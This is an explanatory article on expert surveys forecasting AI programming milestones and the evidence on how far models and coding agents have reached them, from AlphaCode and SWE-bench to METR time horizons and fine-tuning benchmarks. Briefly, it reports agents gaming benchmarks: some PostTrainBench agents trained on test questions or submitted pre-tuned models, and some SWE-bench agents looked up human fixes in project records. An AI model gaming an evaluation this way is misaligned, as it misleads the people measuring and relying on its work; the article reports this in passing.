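Under the fixed-years framing, a respondent certain that the milestone had already been met would answer 100% for 10, 20 and 50 years. A curve that rises steeply in the first week fits these answers almost perfectly, but so does one that stays near zero for six years and rises steeply in the seventh. The 50% date of the fitted curve is therefore close to arbitrary. This framing also tends to produce later forecasts, perhaps because the earliest date respondents are asked about is ten years away.

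Suppose the team fixed all this and gave everyone who answered "already" a curve that stands at 100% from the first day. The aggregate could still be years away. If a share s of respondents say "already" and the others' average curve is G(t), the aggregate is:

F(t) = s + (1 − s) × G(t)

It reaches 50% when G(t) equals (0.5 − s)/(1 − s). As an illustration, suppose that everyone else has the same gamma curve, with k = 2 and a 50% date five years away:

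| Share who say "already" | 50% date, average of the curves | 50% date, median of the curves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 20% | 3.9 years | 5.0 years |
| 40% | 2.2 years | 5.0 years |
| 60% | Immediately | Immediately |

The two-year wait in the 2023 survey could reflect a split among respondents. If 40% thought the task was already done and the rest expected it to take five years, the aggregate would be about two years, even though nobody held that view. The published results don't give the real shares, so the actual answers may be quite different.

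Adamczewski's finding that the choice of curve barely matters offers little reassurance here, because he tested it on human-level AI and whole occupations. Most people placed those many years away, so few can have answered zero. His preferred change, using the median of the curves instead of their average, would make the date in the example much later. His most confident recommendation, showing the range within which the middle half of respondents fall, is more useful because it would reveal a large group who thought the task was already done.

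But the curves can't be the whole explanation for 2022. The raw median doesn't depend on them, and if it was three years, at least half of the people who gave years put the task three or more years away.

### The organisers' reply

The 2025 FAQ answers many criticisms of the survey but doesn't discuss tasks that AI had already achieved. In it, Grace explains that the team keeps the questions almost identical so that it can measure changes in opinion. She also lists experts' "inconsistent and unreliable" predictions as a serious weakness and advises people to treat them as rough estimates.

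Grace and colleagues also concede that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that the answers vary so much that most must be far from the truth. They add that the average of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate.

That defence works when people's errors point in different directions and cancel out. If the wording leads most people to assume that a task is unfinished, their errors all point the same way, and surveying more people only makes the biased estimate more precise. Keeping the wording constant is a good policy for laundry folding, where the date is still in doubt, but for a task that may be finished, the team needs to know whether respondents think it is finished before it can interpret a change in the predicted date.

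### A better question

Grace and colleagues have released the anonymised data, so it should be possible to compare how many people answered zero for Python with how many answered zero for poker. That could partly explain why respondents still placed the milestone in the future. But we can't use the data to tell apart people who had never heard of Codex and people who had but thought zero must be the wrong answer, because both might have typed "3".

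A new version of the question could separate them:

- **Ask about the present first.** Respondents would choose between "a lab can do this now", "not yet" and "not sure". Those who choose "now" would name a system, and only the others would give dates.
- **State what the system may learn from.** One extra sentence would settle whether the training data may include quicksort.
- **Set a pass mark.** For example, the system might have to write correct programs for nine out of ten simple algorithms at the first attempt.
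- **Include a task that everyone knows is finished,** such as beating the world chess champion, which a computer did in 1997. People who give a future date for chess are probably unwilling to write zero. People who write zero for chess but three years for Python either don't know about the coding systems or think they fall short, and a follow-up question could establish which.

Levermore would also prefer to ask what AI has publicly done, as the 2019 survey did, instead of what is feasible.

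The organisers could test a new wording without giving up their long-running comparison. They already assign people at random to different versions of a question, so they could give half of them the old wording and half the new. The difference between the groups would measure how much of the delay came from the question itself.

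## How far have later models and agents gone beyond simple algorithms?

When the 2022 survey opened in June, an AI system could already solve much harder problems than quicksort. In February, the AI company DeepMind had described AlphaCode, which did about as well as the average entrant in online programming contests. Later models outscored almost all the human finalists at the top contests, and coding agents began changing large existing programs. By November 2026, the best public models could complete some tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day.

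### AlphaCode's million attempts

A contest problem usually describes a situation without naming the algorithm that solves it. Entrants have to find one and write a complete program that handles large inputs within a few seconds. Codex solved almost none of the competition problems in APPS on its first attempt.

AlphaCode made an enormous number of attempts and then chose among them:

1. A language model, trained on code from GitHub and then on past contest problems, wrote up to a million programs for each problem.
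2. The system ran each program on the example inputs in the problem's description and threw away the ones that gave wrong answers. This removed about 99% of them.
3. Thousands of programs could still remain, so a second model invented new inputs. The system grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on these inputs and submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all.

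The grouping works even though nobody knows the right outputs for the invented inputs, because correct programs all behave alike while wrong ones can fail in many ways. Suppose that 1,000 programs pass the examples, of which 100 are correct and the other 900 are split evenly between 60 different mistakes. A program picked at random has a 10% chance of being correct. But each mistake accounts for only 15 programs, so the correct group is the largest and the system submits one of its programs first. The method fails if many programs share a mistake, for instance because the model keeps misreading the problem.

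Codex had badly needed something like this to pick out its working programs without the hidden tests.

DeepMind tested AlphaCode on ten recent contests from the site Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 entrants. Its average rank was within the top 54%, close to the middle. Generating more programs brought diminishing gains, because each tenfold increase in their number raised the share of problems solved by about the same number of percentage points each time.

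### Why HumanEval stopped being useful

Meanwhile, language models were getting close to a perfect score on HumanEval's short problems. Codex had solved 28.8% of them at the first attempt in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 67% in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 92% in June 2024, which left only 13 of the 164 problems unsolved. A difference of two percentage points between two models is about three problems, which could easily be luck.

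The scores had also become less trustworthy. HumanEval's problems and solutions had been on public websites since 2021, so newer models had probably seen many of them in training. The tests were too lenient as well. When a project called EvalPlus expanded them about 80-fold in 2023, the score of one version of GPT-4 fell from 88% to 76%.

Even 76% is far above Codex's score, so contamination and weak tests are unlikely to explain most of the improvement. The scores also fit 80,000 Hours' dates of 2023 and 2024 for simple Python, at least if 80,000 Hours means dependable code.

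### The 2025 contest finals

In September 2024, OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They learn to do this by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, and programming problems suit the method well.

At first, these models still needed a procedure like AlphaCode's. On problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, the main programming contest for school students, one OpenAI system generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem and chose among them using human-designed rules. It scored at about the 49th percentile of contestants. OpenAI's next model, o3, did much better on the same problems without those rules. It sometimes wrote a slow, simple program first, then used that program's answers to check a faster one.

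At the 2025 olympiad, an OpenAI system worked under the same time and submission limits as the contestants. Its score would have placed it sixth among the 330 human contestants and earned a gold medal.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest, a competition for university teams, held its 2025 world finals in September. The best human team solved 11 of the 12 problems in five hours. OpenAI's models solved all 12, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, including one that no human team solved.

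These problems are much harder than quicksort, but the format is similar to that of the Python milestone. The system gets a complete specification with examples and writes a program from scratch. The time limits also require the program to be efficient. However, contest judges don't consider readability, and contest programs are often messy.

### How a coding agent works

Professional programmers mostly change software that already exists. A bug may involve three files out of several thousand, and the person who reports it usually doesn't know which three. Codex could not search for those files because its only input was the text in its prompt and it never ran anything.

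A coding agent can, because it works in a loop. The language model still only writes text, but a surrounding program, often called a scaffold, treats some of that text as commands. Suppose that a calendar application crashes on 29 February:

1. The scaffold gives the model the bug report and a list of the commands it may use.
2. The model writes a command, such as a search for every file that mentions leap years.
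3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the results to the text that the model reads next.
4. The model writes another command. It might open a file, write a short test that reproduces the crash, edit the code, or run the test again.
5. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or text.

If the first fix fails, the model gets the error message and can try something else. An early experiment showed how much this helps. In 2024, researchers at Princeton University gave GPT-4 Turbo real bug reports along with files that a search tool had picked out. The model fixed 1.3% of the bugs in a single attempt, and 12.5% when it worked in the researchers' agent, SWE-agent.

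### SWE-bench and the doubts about it

Those bug reports came from SWE-bench, a benchmark that many of the same researchers had published in October 2023. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a reported problem that a programmer later fixed. The AI system gets the report and the code as it was just before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem.

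A computer then runs two groups of the project's tests, which the system doesn't see. Tests in the first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the problem is fixed. Tests in the second group passed before and after, so they check whether the change has broken anything else.

Some of the tasks turned out to be vague or impossible. In August 2024, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that professional developers had screened. Scores on it rose quickly:

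| Date | Model | Version of SWE-bench | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2, without an agent | Full | 2% |
| Spring 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo in SWE-agent | Full | 12.5% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated version | Verified | 49% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Verified | 62% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Verified | 75% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 81% |

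Part of the jump between the second and third rows comes from the switch to the screened tasks.

The later scores are hard to interpret. The projects are popular and public, so a model may have read the human fix during training. In 2025, researchers also noticed that some agents could look up the fix in the project's records, because the testing software had left later changes there.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, citing faulty tests and memorized answers. It had audited 138 tasks that its models often failed and found that at least 59% of them, or about 82 tasks, had tests that rejected working programs. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. These faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a score in the low 80s may be about as high as a model can get without luck or prior knowledge of the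 expected answer. OpenAI also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the human fixes from memory.

The rise from 2% to 81% can't be mostly an artefact, since agents now do the same kind of work on private code that no model has seen. But the last few points are weak evidence of which model is better. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee instead compares models on an index that combines several software benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 164.

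### Measuring tasks by their length

Benchmark percentages also don't show how big the tasks are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the team measures it. METR pays experienced professionals to do software, machine learning and security tasks as quickly as they can. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer:

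P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how steeply success declines. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2.

GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a page on the forum LessWrong. Fitting the curve to those two points gives b ≈ 0.81 and predicts success on about 66% of one-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks. A model can therefore complete some tasks much longer than its 50% horizon and still fail on many that are much shorter.

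METR found that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

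Horizons have grown at a remarkable rate:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public models, on new tasks | By November 2026 | Up to 27 hours |

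The figures for Opus come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, in which Cotra (2026) warns against taking the 12 hours literally. The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly every task in METR's collection. By May 2026, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

METR therefore built a harder set of tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the 27-hour figure and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months is one doubling about every 4.2 months. The two rates needn't agree exactly, because METR fits a trend to many models and the first and last horizons come from different sets of tasks.

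### How solid are the 27 hours?

The speed of the trend is better established than the length of any one horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But people differ a lot in how long they take, and a systematic error as large as those differences would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

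Measured human completion times are also scarcest for the longest tasks. In a January update, METR (2026) had measured times for only five of its 31 long tasks and used estimates for the others. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the times in the new set are also estimates.

Doubling a task's length also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the progress before 2025 look less impressive, but not the progress since, which has all been on tasks longer than half an hour.

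A bigger concern is that METR's tasks are tidier than ordinary work. They have clear instructions, need little background knowledge, and mostly have answers a computer can check. METR compares its human completion times to those of a new hire or freelancer, because someone who already knows a project could often do equivalent work faster.

Results are much weaker on messier work. In September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's November figures, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models.

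In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from data like these that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do at work. He estimates that the horizon for real tasks at 80% reliability is about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. His estimates from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

Naam is right that a benchmark horizon doesn't carry over to a typical working day. His ratios are less reliable, because he compares the company data with horizons inferred from a general index of model ability rather than measured by METR. Some requests at work may also be impossible for anyone to fulfill, an objection he discusses. An 80% horizon is much shorter than a 50% one, so his nine minutes and METR's 27 hours aren't directly comparable.

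### Efficient and readable?

The Python milestone required concise, efficient and human-readable code, but most of these benchmarks measure none of the three. Researchers have begun to test efficiency and readability separately.

Meaden, Jarosz and colleagues (2025), in *COMPASS*, tested three models on 50 problems from contests run by Codility, a company that makes coding tests. Each model wrote 64 Python programs per problem. One set of tests checked for correct answers, and another used very large inputs with strict time limits, so that a slow method would fail even if its answers were right. Software that looks for faults such as duplicated code and deeply nested steps then gave each program a quality score. The average scores out of 100 were:

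| Model | Correctness | Efficiency | Code quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 95.6 | 93.0 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 85.4 | 93.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.2 | 35.4 | 92.3 |

Claude Opus 4 wrote tidy programs that were often too slow. Many of Codex's solutions to APPS problems were also too slow in 2021, although o4-mini-high had largely overcome this fault by 2025. Code quality had almost no correlation with correctness (r = 0.09) or efficiency (r = 0.02), so a high contest score is a poor guide to whether the code is pleasant to read. The problems are hard, and the human average was 23%.

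All three models are well out of date. Kinniment and colleagues found that current models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks, and the optimization tasks mostly involve making programs faster. In a newer pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours speeding up a script that trains a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The pilot measures people and AI working together, but it suggests that within a few months AI became much more helpful for improving efficiency.

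*When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?* (Temkulkiat, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2026) examined the readability of Python code that three coding agents had contributed to popular open-source projects. The study used a tool that sorts Python's features into six levels, like those for learners of French or German. A plain "if" statement is at the lowest level, and a few rarely used features are at the highest.

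Just over 90% of the features in the agents' code belonged to the two basic levels, and under 2% to the two advanced ones. In the 39 projects where both people and agents had contributed, their code had a broadly similar mix of levels. Someone who knows basic Python should therefore recognise most of what an agent writes.

However, a reader can recognise every simple feature in a program and still not understand the program as a whole, and the team did not ask anyone to read the code. They also looked only at changes that projects had accepted, so reviewers may already have rejected the worst changes.

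The tool also shows how two of the survey's adjectives can conflict. The shortest Python quicksorts use list comprehensions, which build a list in one line and which the tool places at the fourth of the six levels. A longer version with ordinary loops would get an easier rating, although most Python programmers would probably prefer the short one.

### Would a maintainer accept it?

About half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not satisfy the maintainers who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, according to METR research that *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) summarises. The reasons included poor code quality and failure to follow the project's conventions.

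METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes by AI agents and 47 of the original human fixes, without telling them which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though their projects had adopted all of them. Human reviewers are evidently inconsistent, and METR's estimate of about half allows for this.

This is good evidence that passing tests is too low a standard for professional code. It is weaker evidence about what agents can do today, because the models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their code in response to review comments, as human contributors normally do.

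The standard is also much higher than the survey's, because a standalone quicksort function doesn't have to follow an existing project's conventions, and a reader can check all of it in a minute.

More recent tests, which cover more than code, still show a gap between working and acceptable output. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In METR's November report, staff judged evaluations that models had designed for METR's research. Faisal reports that none was good enough to use, although the best had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

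### More code, but how much more software?

Faster coding doesn't necessarily speed up the delivery of finished products by the same amount, so companies may not be producing far more software even if agents write acceptable code this quickly.

In early 2025, it wasn't clear that AI saved experienced programmers any time. METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. A later round, with better tools, suggested that AI did save time. But many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult.

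By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its researchers contributed code faster and ran more experiments. It did not expect research as a whole to speed up as much, because the process has many potential bottlenecks.

Commercial software has bottlenecks too, because besides writing the code, somebody has to decide what to build, review the changes, test the whole product and persuade people to use it. If AI speeds up only the coding, work piles up at the other stages. For example, if coding takes 40% of the time on a project and AI makes it three times as fast, the whole project still takes about 73% as long as before.

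### From ten lines to 100,000

A compact quicksort has fewer than ten lines, and a programmer who knows the method could write and test it in perhaps 15 minutes. A 27-hour task takes more than 100 times as long.

Epoch AI examined the public code of OpenAI's current coding agent, also called Codex, and the work of its 41 core contributors. Three language models estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to write each accepted change without AI. By these estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

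The estimates are rough. For a typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest, and the 2% figure is based on only 101 working days. Epoch AI also treats the results as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI, people would have built less or something simpler.

Agents can also write an entire large program. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. Over nearly 2,000 sessions costing about $20,000, they wrote about 100,000 lines, around 10,000 times as many as a short quicksort. The compiler could build Linux, the operating system whose source code Karpathy's network had imitated in 2015 without producing useful code.

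Carlini supplied the tests and designed the system in which the agents worked, so his part went beyond typing a single request. The resulting compiler would probably also have fallen short of the qualities named in the survey. He found its code reasonable but well below what an expert would write. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those from GCC, a standard free compiler, even with all of GCC's speed improvements switched off.

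## Have the harder coding tasks added in 2023 been reached?

The 2023 survey added seven tasks, five of them about software and AI research. By December 2026, AI had found and patched security flaws in widely used software and had fine-tuned open language models, both earlier than researchers expected. It could probably also build a website that takes payments and replicate a machine learning paper, but no published test seems to cover everything those two tasks require. It is still doubtful whether AI can run a study and write a publishable paper by itself.

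| Task | 50% date in the 2023 survey | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments | By 2028 | Probably feasible by early 2026, but security is untested |
| Find and patch a security flaw | Between about 2030 and 2033 | Reached by August 2025 |
| Fine-tune an open language model | By 2028 | Reached by March 2026, and probably feasible much earlier |
| Replicate a machine learning paper | About 2035 | Probably feasible, but untested against the survey's standard |
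| Run a study and write a paper | About 2042 | Some near misses, no clear success |

The other two new tasks were wiring a house and solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

The date for the security flaw is less exact than the rest because Grace and colleagues show it only in a chart. The chart lists 39 tasks from earliest to latest, and this one is 33rd. Bestselling fiction, which AI Impacts puts at about 2030, comes before it. Researchers placed only the six tasks after it more than ten years away.

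All these dates, like the 2016 date for the Python milestone, have wide ranges around them, so reaching a task two years before its 50% date is not very surprising.

The five new items are clearer than the Python one. The survey team refined them over several rounds of interviews with computer science graduate students and others, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Each item requires the system to work without further human input. The survey doesn't specify whether this rules out help before the work starts, such as setting up accounts and tools, or after it ends, such as approving the result. It also sets no success rate for any of the items.

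### A website that takes payments

The system gets "a set of specifications" and has to build the site from scratch, "including the frontend, backend, and secure payment integration". The frontend is what visitors see in their browsers, and the backend is the program and database on the server.

Most sites leave the handling of card numbers to a payment company such as Stripe. A purchase then works roughly like this:

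1. The customer clicks "buy", and the site's server asks the payment company to start a payment for the right amount.
2. The customer types the card number into a form that the payment company provides, so the site never sees it.
3. The payment company charges the card and sends the server a notification.
4. The server checks that the notification is genuine, marks the order as paid and arranges delivery.

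The last step is easy to get wrong. If the server doesn't check where the notification came from, a fraudster could send a fake one and get free goods. Payment companies also sometimes send the same notification twice, and a program that doesn't check for duplicates would ship two orders for one payment.

A one-page shop with a single product would satisfy the wording, and payment companies publish sample code for sites like that. In 2023, GPT-4 could write much of such a site, but a person had to create the files, run the program and paste error messages back into the chat. The rule about human input therefore excludes a chatbot that only writes code but allows a coding agent, which does those steps itself.

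*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on more ambitious sites. It gave 16 models written specifications for web applications, such as one for finding and reserving parking spaces, and up to five hours to build each. The models worked without help, but they could install software, run their programs and try out the application in a browser.

Another AI system then clicked through each finished application as a customer would. It followed a set of workflows, such as creating an account, posting a message and signing out. A workflow averages about 11 steps and passes if at least 90% of them succeed. An application's score is the share of its workflows that pass.

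| Applications in the test | Number | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments or email | 37 | 71% | 64% | 34% |
| Email only | 4 | 55% | 46% | 23% |
| Payments, with or without email | 9 | 26% | 38% | 13% |
| All | 50 | 62% | 58% | 29% |

Applications with payments had by far the lowest scores. Payments may be only part of the reason, since a business that charges customers usually needs a more complicated site. Nine applications are too few to show that Opus was better at payments. The overall scores have a margin of error of about five percentage points, which implies a margin of about 11 points for a group of nine.

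These scores aren't the probability that a site can take a payment. A shop could charge cards correctly but fail a workflow because it has no search filter, or look complete but never charge anyone. Missing features accounted for 47% of the failures in applications that started, and problems with logins and permissions for another 20%.

The five best models built 250 applications between them, of which 22 passed every workflow and 32 scored zero.

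Mistakes by the AI grader may have lowered the scores a little. The grader agreed with human reviewers on 86% of steps, while the reviewers agreed with each other on 89% to 94%. If the grader wrongly failed 14% of steps at random, a perfect 11-step workflow would pass about 53% of the time. The real effect must be much smaller, because GPT-5.3-Codex passed 82% of workflows on the easiest applications.

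The amount of testing the models did on their own work is a more useful clue to their low scores. Models that used the browser more while building tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.72. GPT-5.2 used it about 26 times per application and scored 54%, while the closely related GPT-5.2-Codex used it nine times and scored 38%. This doesn't prove that testing caused the difference, but a model that never opens its site can miss faults that testing would reveal, such as a "buy" button that does nothing.

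The biggest gap in the evidence concerns the requirement that the site be "secure". Tran and colleagues did not measure security, and their payments ran in a test mode that moves no money. *Alipay-PIBench* (2026) fills part of this gap with advanced scenarios that require code to handle invalid or duplicate notifications, abnormal transactions and unsafe refunds. However, its agents add payments to an existing project, so it doesn't test whether they can build a secure site from scratch.

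Tran and colleagues also gave the agents in *Vibe Code Bench* the payment service's login details, chose the programming tools and wrote detailed advice on common technical problems. This advance help seems compatible with the survey's wording, which allows specifications. A real shop also needs a person or company to open an account with the payment provider, but respondents are very unlikely to have meant that the AI must handle that legal paperwork itself.

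Two other benchmarks differ in how much human input they involve. In *VISTA* (2026), agents turn page designs into working applications unattended, which is close to what the survey describes. *EvoWeb* (2026) gives agents one request after another in the voice of a casual product owner and tests that old features still work after each change. Most customers probably behave like that product owner, but the survey's task ends with the first finished site.

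A well-funded lab could probably have met this milestone by early 2026, up to about two years before the 50% date. The milestone requires only one working site, which can be small, and under the survey's definition of "feasible" the lab has up to a year to build a system for the task. The best public models have improved a great deal since Tran and colleagues ran their test. Someone who takes "secure" seriously could reasonably wait for a test in which specialists try to cheat a site that AI built alone before concluding that the milestone has been met.

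### A patched security flaw

For this task, the system gets a one-sentence description and must find and fix a security flaw in open-source software with more than 100,000 users.

Taken literally, this task was possible before researchers were asked about it. Since 2019, GitHub has offered Dependabot, which checks a project's components against a database of known flaws and automatically proposes upgrades to safe versions. That satisfies the item's wording, which doesn't require the flaw to be new or the system to write the fix. But researchers expected this task to be achieved in the 2030s, so they must have imagined something harder, presumably finding an unknown flaw and writing new code to fix it.

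Machines had also done a simpler version of that in 2016, when automatic systems found and patched flaws in programs without human help at a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The organisers had written the programs for the contest, and nobody used them for anything else.

In August 2023, two months before the survey, DARPA announced the AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source projects, and the teams' systems had to find and fix them. The systems combined language models with older methods of finding bugs, and people could not intervene once a round started.

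In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task.

The 11 patches matter most for the survey's question because they fix real flaws that the projects' own developers had overlooked. Planted flaws may be easier to spot, and removing them doesn't make the public version any safer.

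The competition's specialised systems should count because they did the work unattended, and the survey question was about what a lab could build, not what a general chatbot could do on request. That makes August 2025 the latest date for the milestone, four to eight years before the researchers' 50% date. The competition doesn't match the survey's wording perfectly, since the systems had far more than one sentence to work from. Their teams had also spent two years designing them for exactly this job, and the organisers chose which software to examine.

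Other projects show why the human role can be hard to define. In October 2024, Google's Big Sleep system found a flaw in SQLite, one of the world's most widely used databases. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, so AI did only the first half of the task. A year later, Google DeepMind reported that its agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. CodeMender wrote the fixes, but human researchers reviewed each one before submitting it.

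That review counts as "more input from humans" if the reviewers' comments helped the AI correct mistakes, but not if they only accepted or rejected patches the AI had finished by itself.

Almost every large project requires a person to approve changes, so an AI can't get a fix adopted there on its own, however good its code is. A stricter standard that counted a flaw as patched only once the project adopted the fix would therefore test the project's rules rather than the AI's ability.

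Approval has become a serious bottleneck. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but initially kept it from the public because it was so good at finding flaws. The model found more than 2,000 previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. More than 99% of the flaws it found were still unpatched when eWeek's *‘Patch Wave’ Warning* appeared.

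Later figures for patching were better but still low. Of the first 530 serious flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers, 75 (about 14%) had been patched, according to *AI now finds software vulnerabilities faster than they get patched*. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did much better, fixing 271 flaws it had found while testing the model.

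These figures measure how fast people can check reports and release fixes, so they are weak evidence about whether AI could have written the fixes. They do suggest that maintainers were not yet willing to accept AI patches without careful checks, which is sensible because a bad patch can break software for millions of people or leave the flaw in place.

### A fine-tuned language model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, as OpenAI did when it turned GPT into Codex. In the survey's task, an AI system gets a one-sentence description, downloads an open model and fine-tunes it. The fine-tuned model must do better than the original on "some predetermined benchmark metric".

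This is much easier to achieve than it sounds, because any real improvement on a single test is enough. Raw language models often score badly because they answer in the wrong format or keep writing after answering. A short training run on correctly formatted examples can raise the score without teaching the model anything new about the subject.

The training is also cheap. A common method called LoRA, which researchers at Microsoft published in 2021, leaves the model's original numbers alone and learns a small correction to them:

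W′ = W + BA

W is one of the many grids of numbers inside the model. Suppose it has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers. B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W contains. Training a small model this way requires only one graphics processor, and free software automates most of the process.

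In 2023, a lab could probably have connected GPT-4 to a standard fine-tuning program. GPT-4 would have read the sentence and picked a model, a benchmark and some training data, and the program would have run the fine-tuning. If so, this task was already feasible in the survey's sense when researchers placed it up to five years away. They had made the same kind of mistake about the Python milestone, although no well-known system like Codex had demonstrated this task.

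PostTrainBench, a benchmark by researchers in Tübingen and elsewhere, provided direct evidence by March 2026. Each agent got a small open model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one powerful graphics processor. It had to find its own data on the web, choose a training method and run the experiments. The study used four models and seven benchmarks, including HumanEval.

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, scored an average of 23.2%, about three times the original models' 7.5%. The developers' own fine-tuned versions of those models averaged 51.1%. The agents therefore easily met the survey's standard but did much worse than professional teams, who had far more time and computing power and were trying to make a model good at many things.

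In one case, an agent outscored professionals at training a model to use software tools. Google's Gemma 3 4B scored 89% on a test of this skill after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max trained it, compared with 67% for Google's own fine-tuned version.

Some agents cheated by training a model on the test questions, or by downloading a version that its developer had already fine-tuned and submitting that. Training on the test questions would technically satisfy the survey's wording because it raises the score, but it would not produce a better model.

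An agent can also report a false improvement without cheating. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of HumanEval's 164 problems, its score will vary by about four percentage points between runs by chance. If an agent makes 20 versions that are no better than the original and keeps the one with the highest score, that version will appear to have gained about seven points on average. A fair test of this milestone therefore needs new questions or repeated runs. The gains on PostTrainBench are too large and too widespread for luck to explain them all.

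Human input matters less for this task than for the others. People chose the model and the benchmark in advance, which the survey's word "predetermined" allows, and the agents then worked alone. Agents had clearly reached the milestone by March 2026, up to about two years before the 50% date.

### A replicated research paper

In the survey's task, an AI system must replicate a study from a leading machine learning conference to the standard of the ML Reproducibility Challenge. Volunteers in this yearly event, many of them students doing it for a university course, check whether the claims in published papers hold up.

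The survey links to the 2022 challenge, whose rules make the task easier in some ways than "replicate" suggests. Participants could use the original authors' code and data, if available, and could focus on a paper's central claims. Reports that failed to confirm those claims were equally welcome. However, reviewers expected more than a rerun of the original code. Good reports tried the method on other data or with other settings, and explained what was easy and what was difficult.

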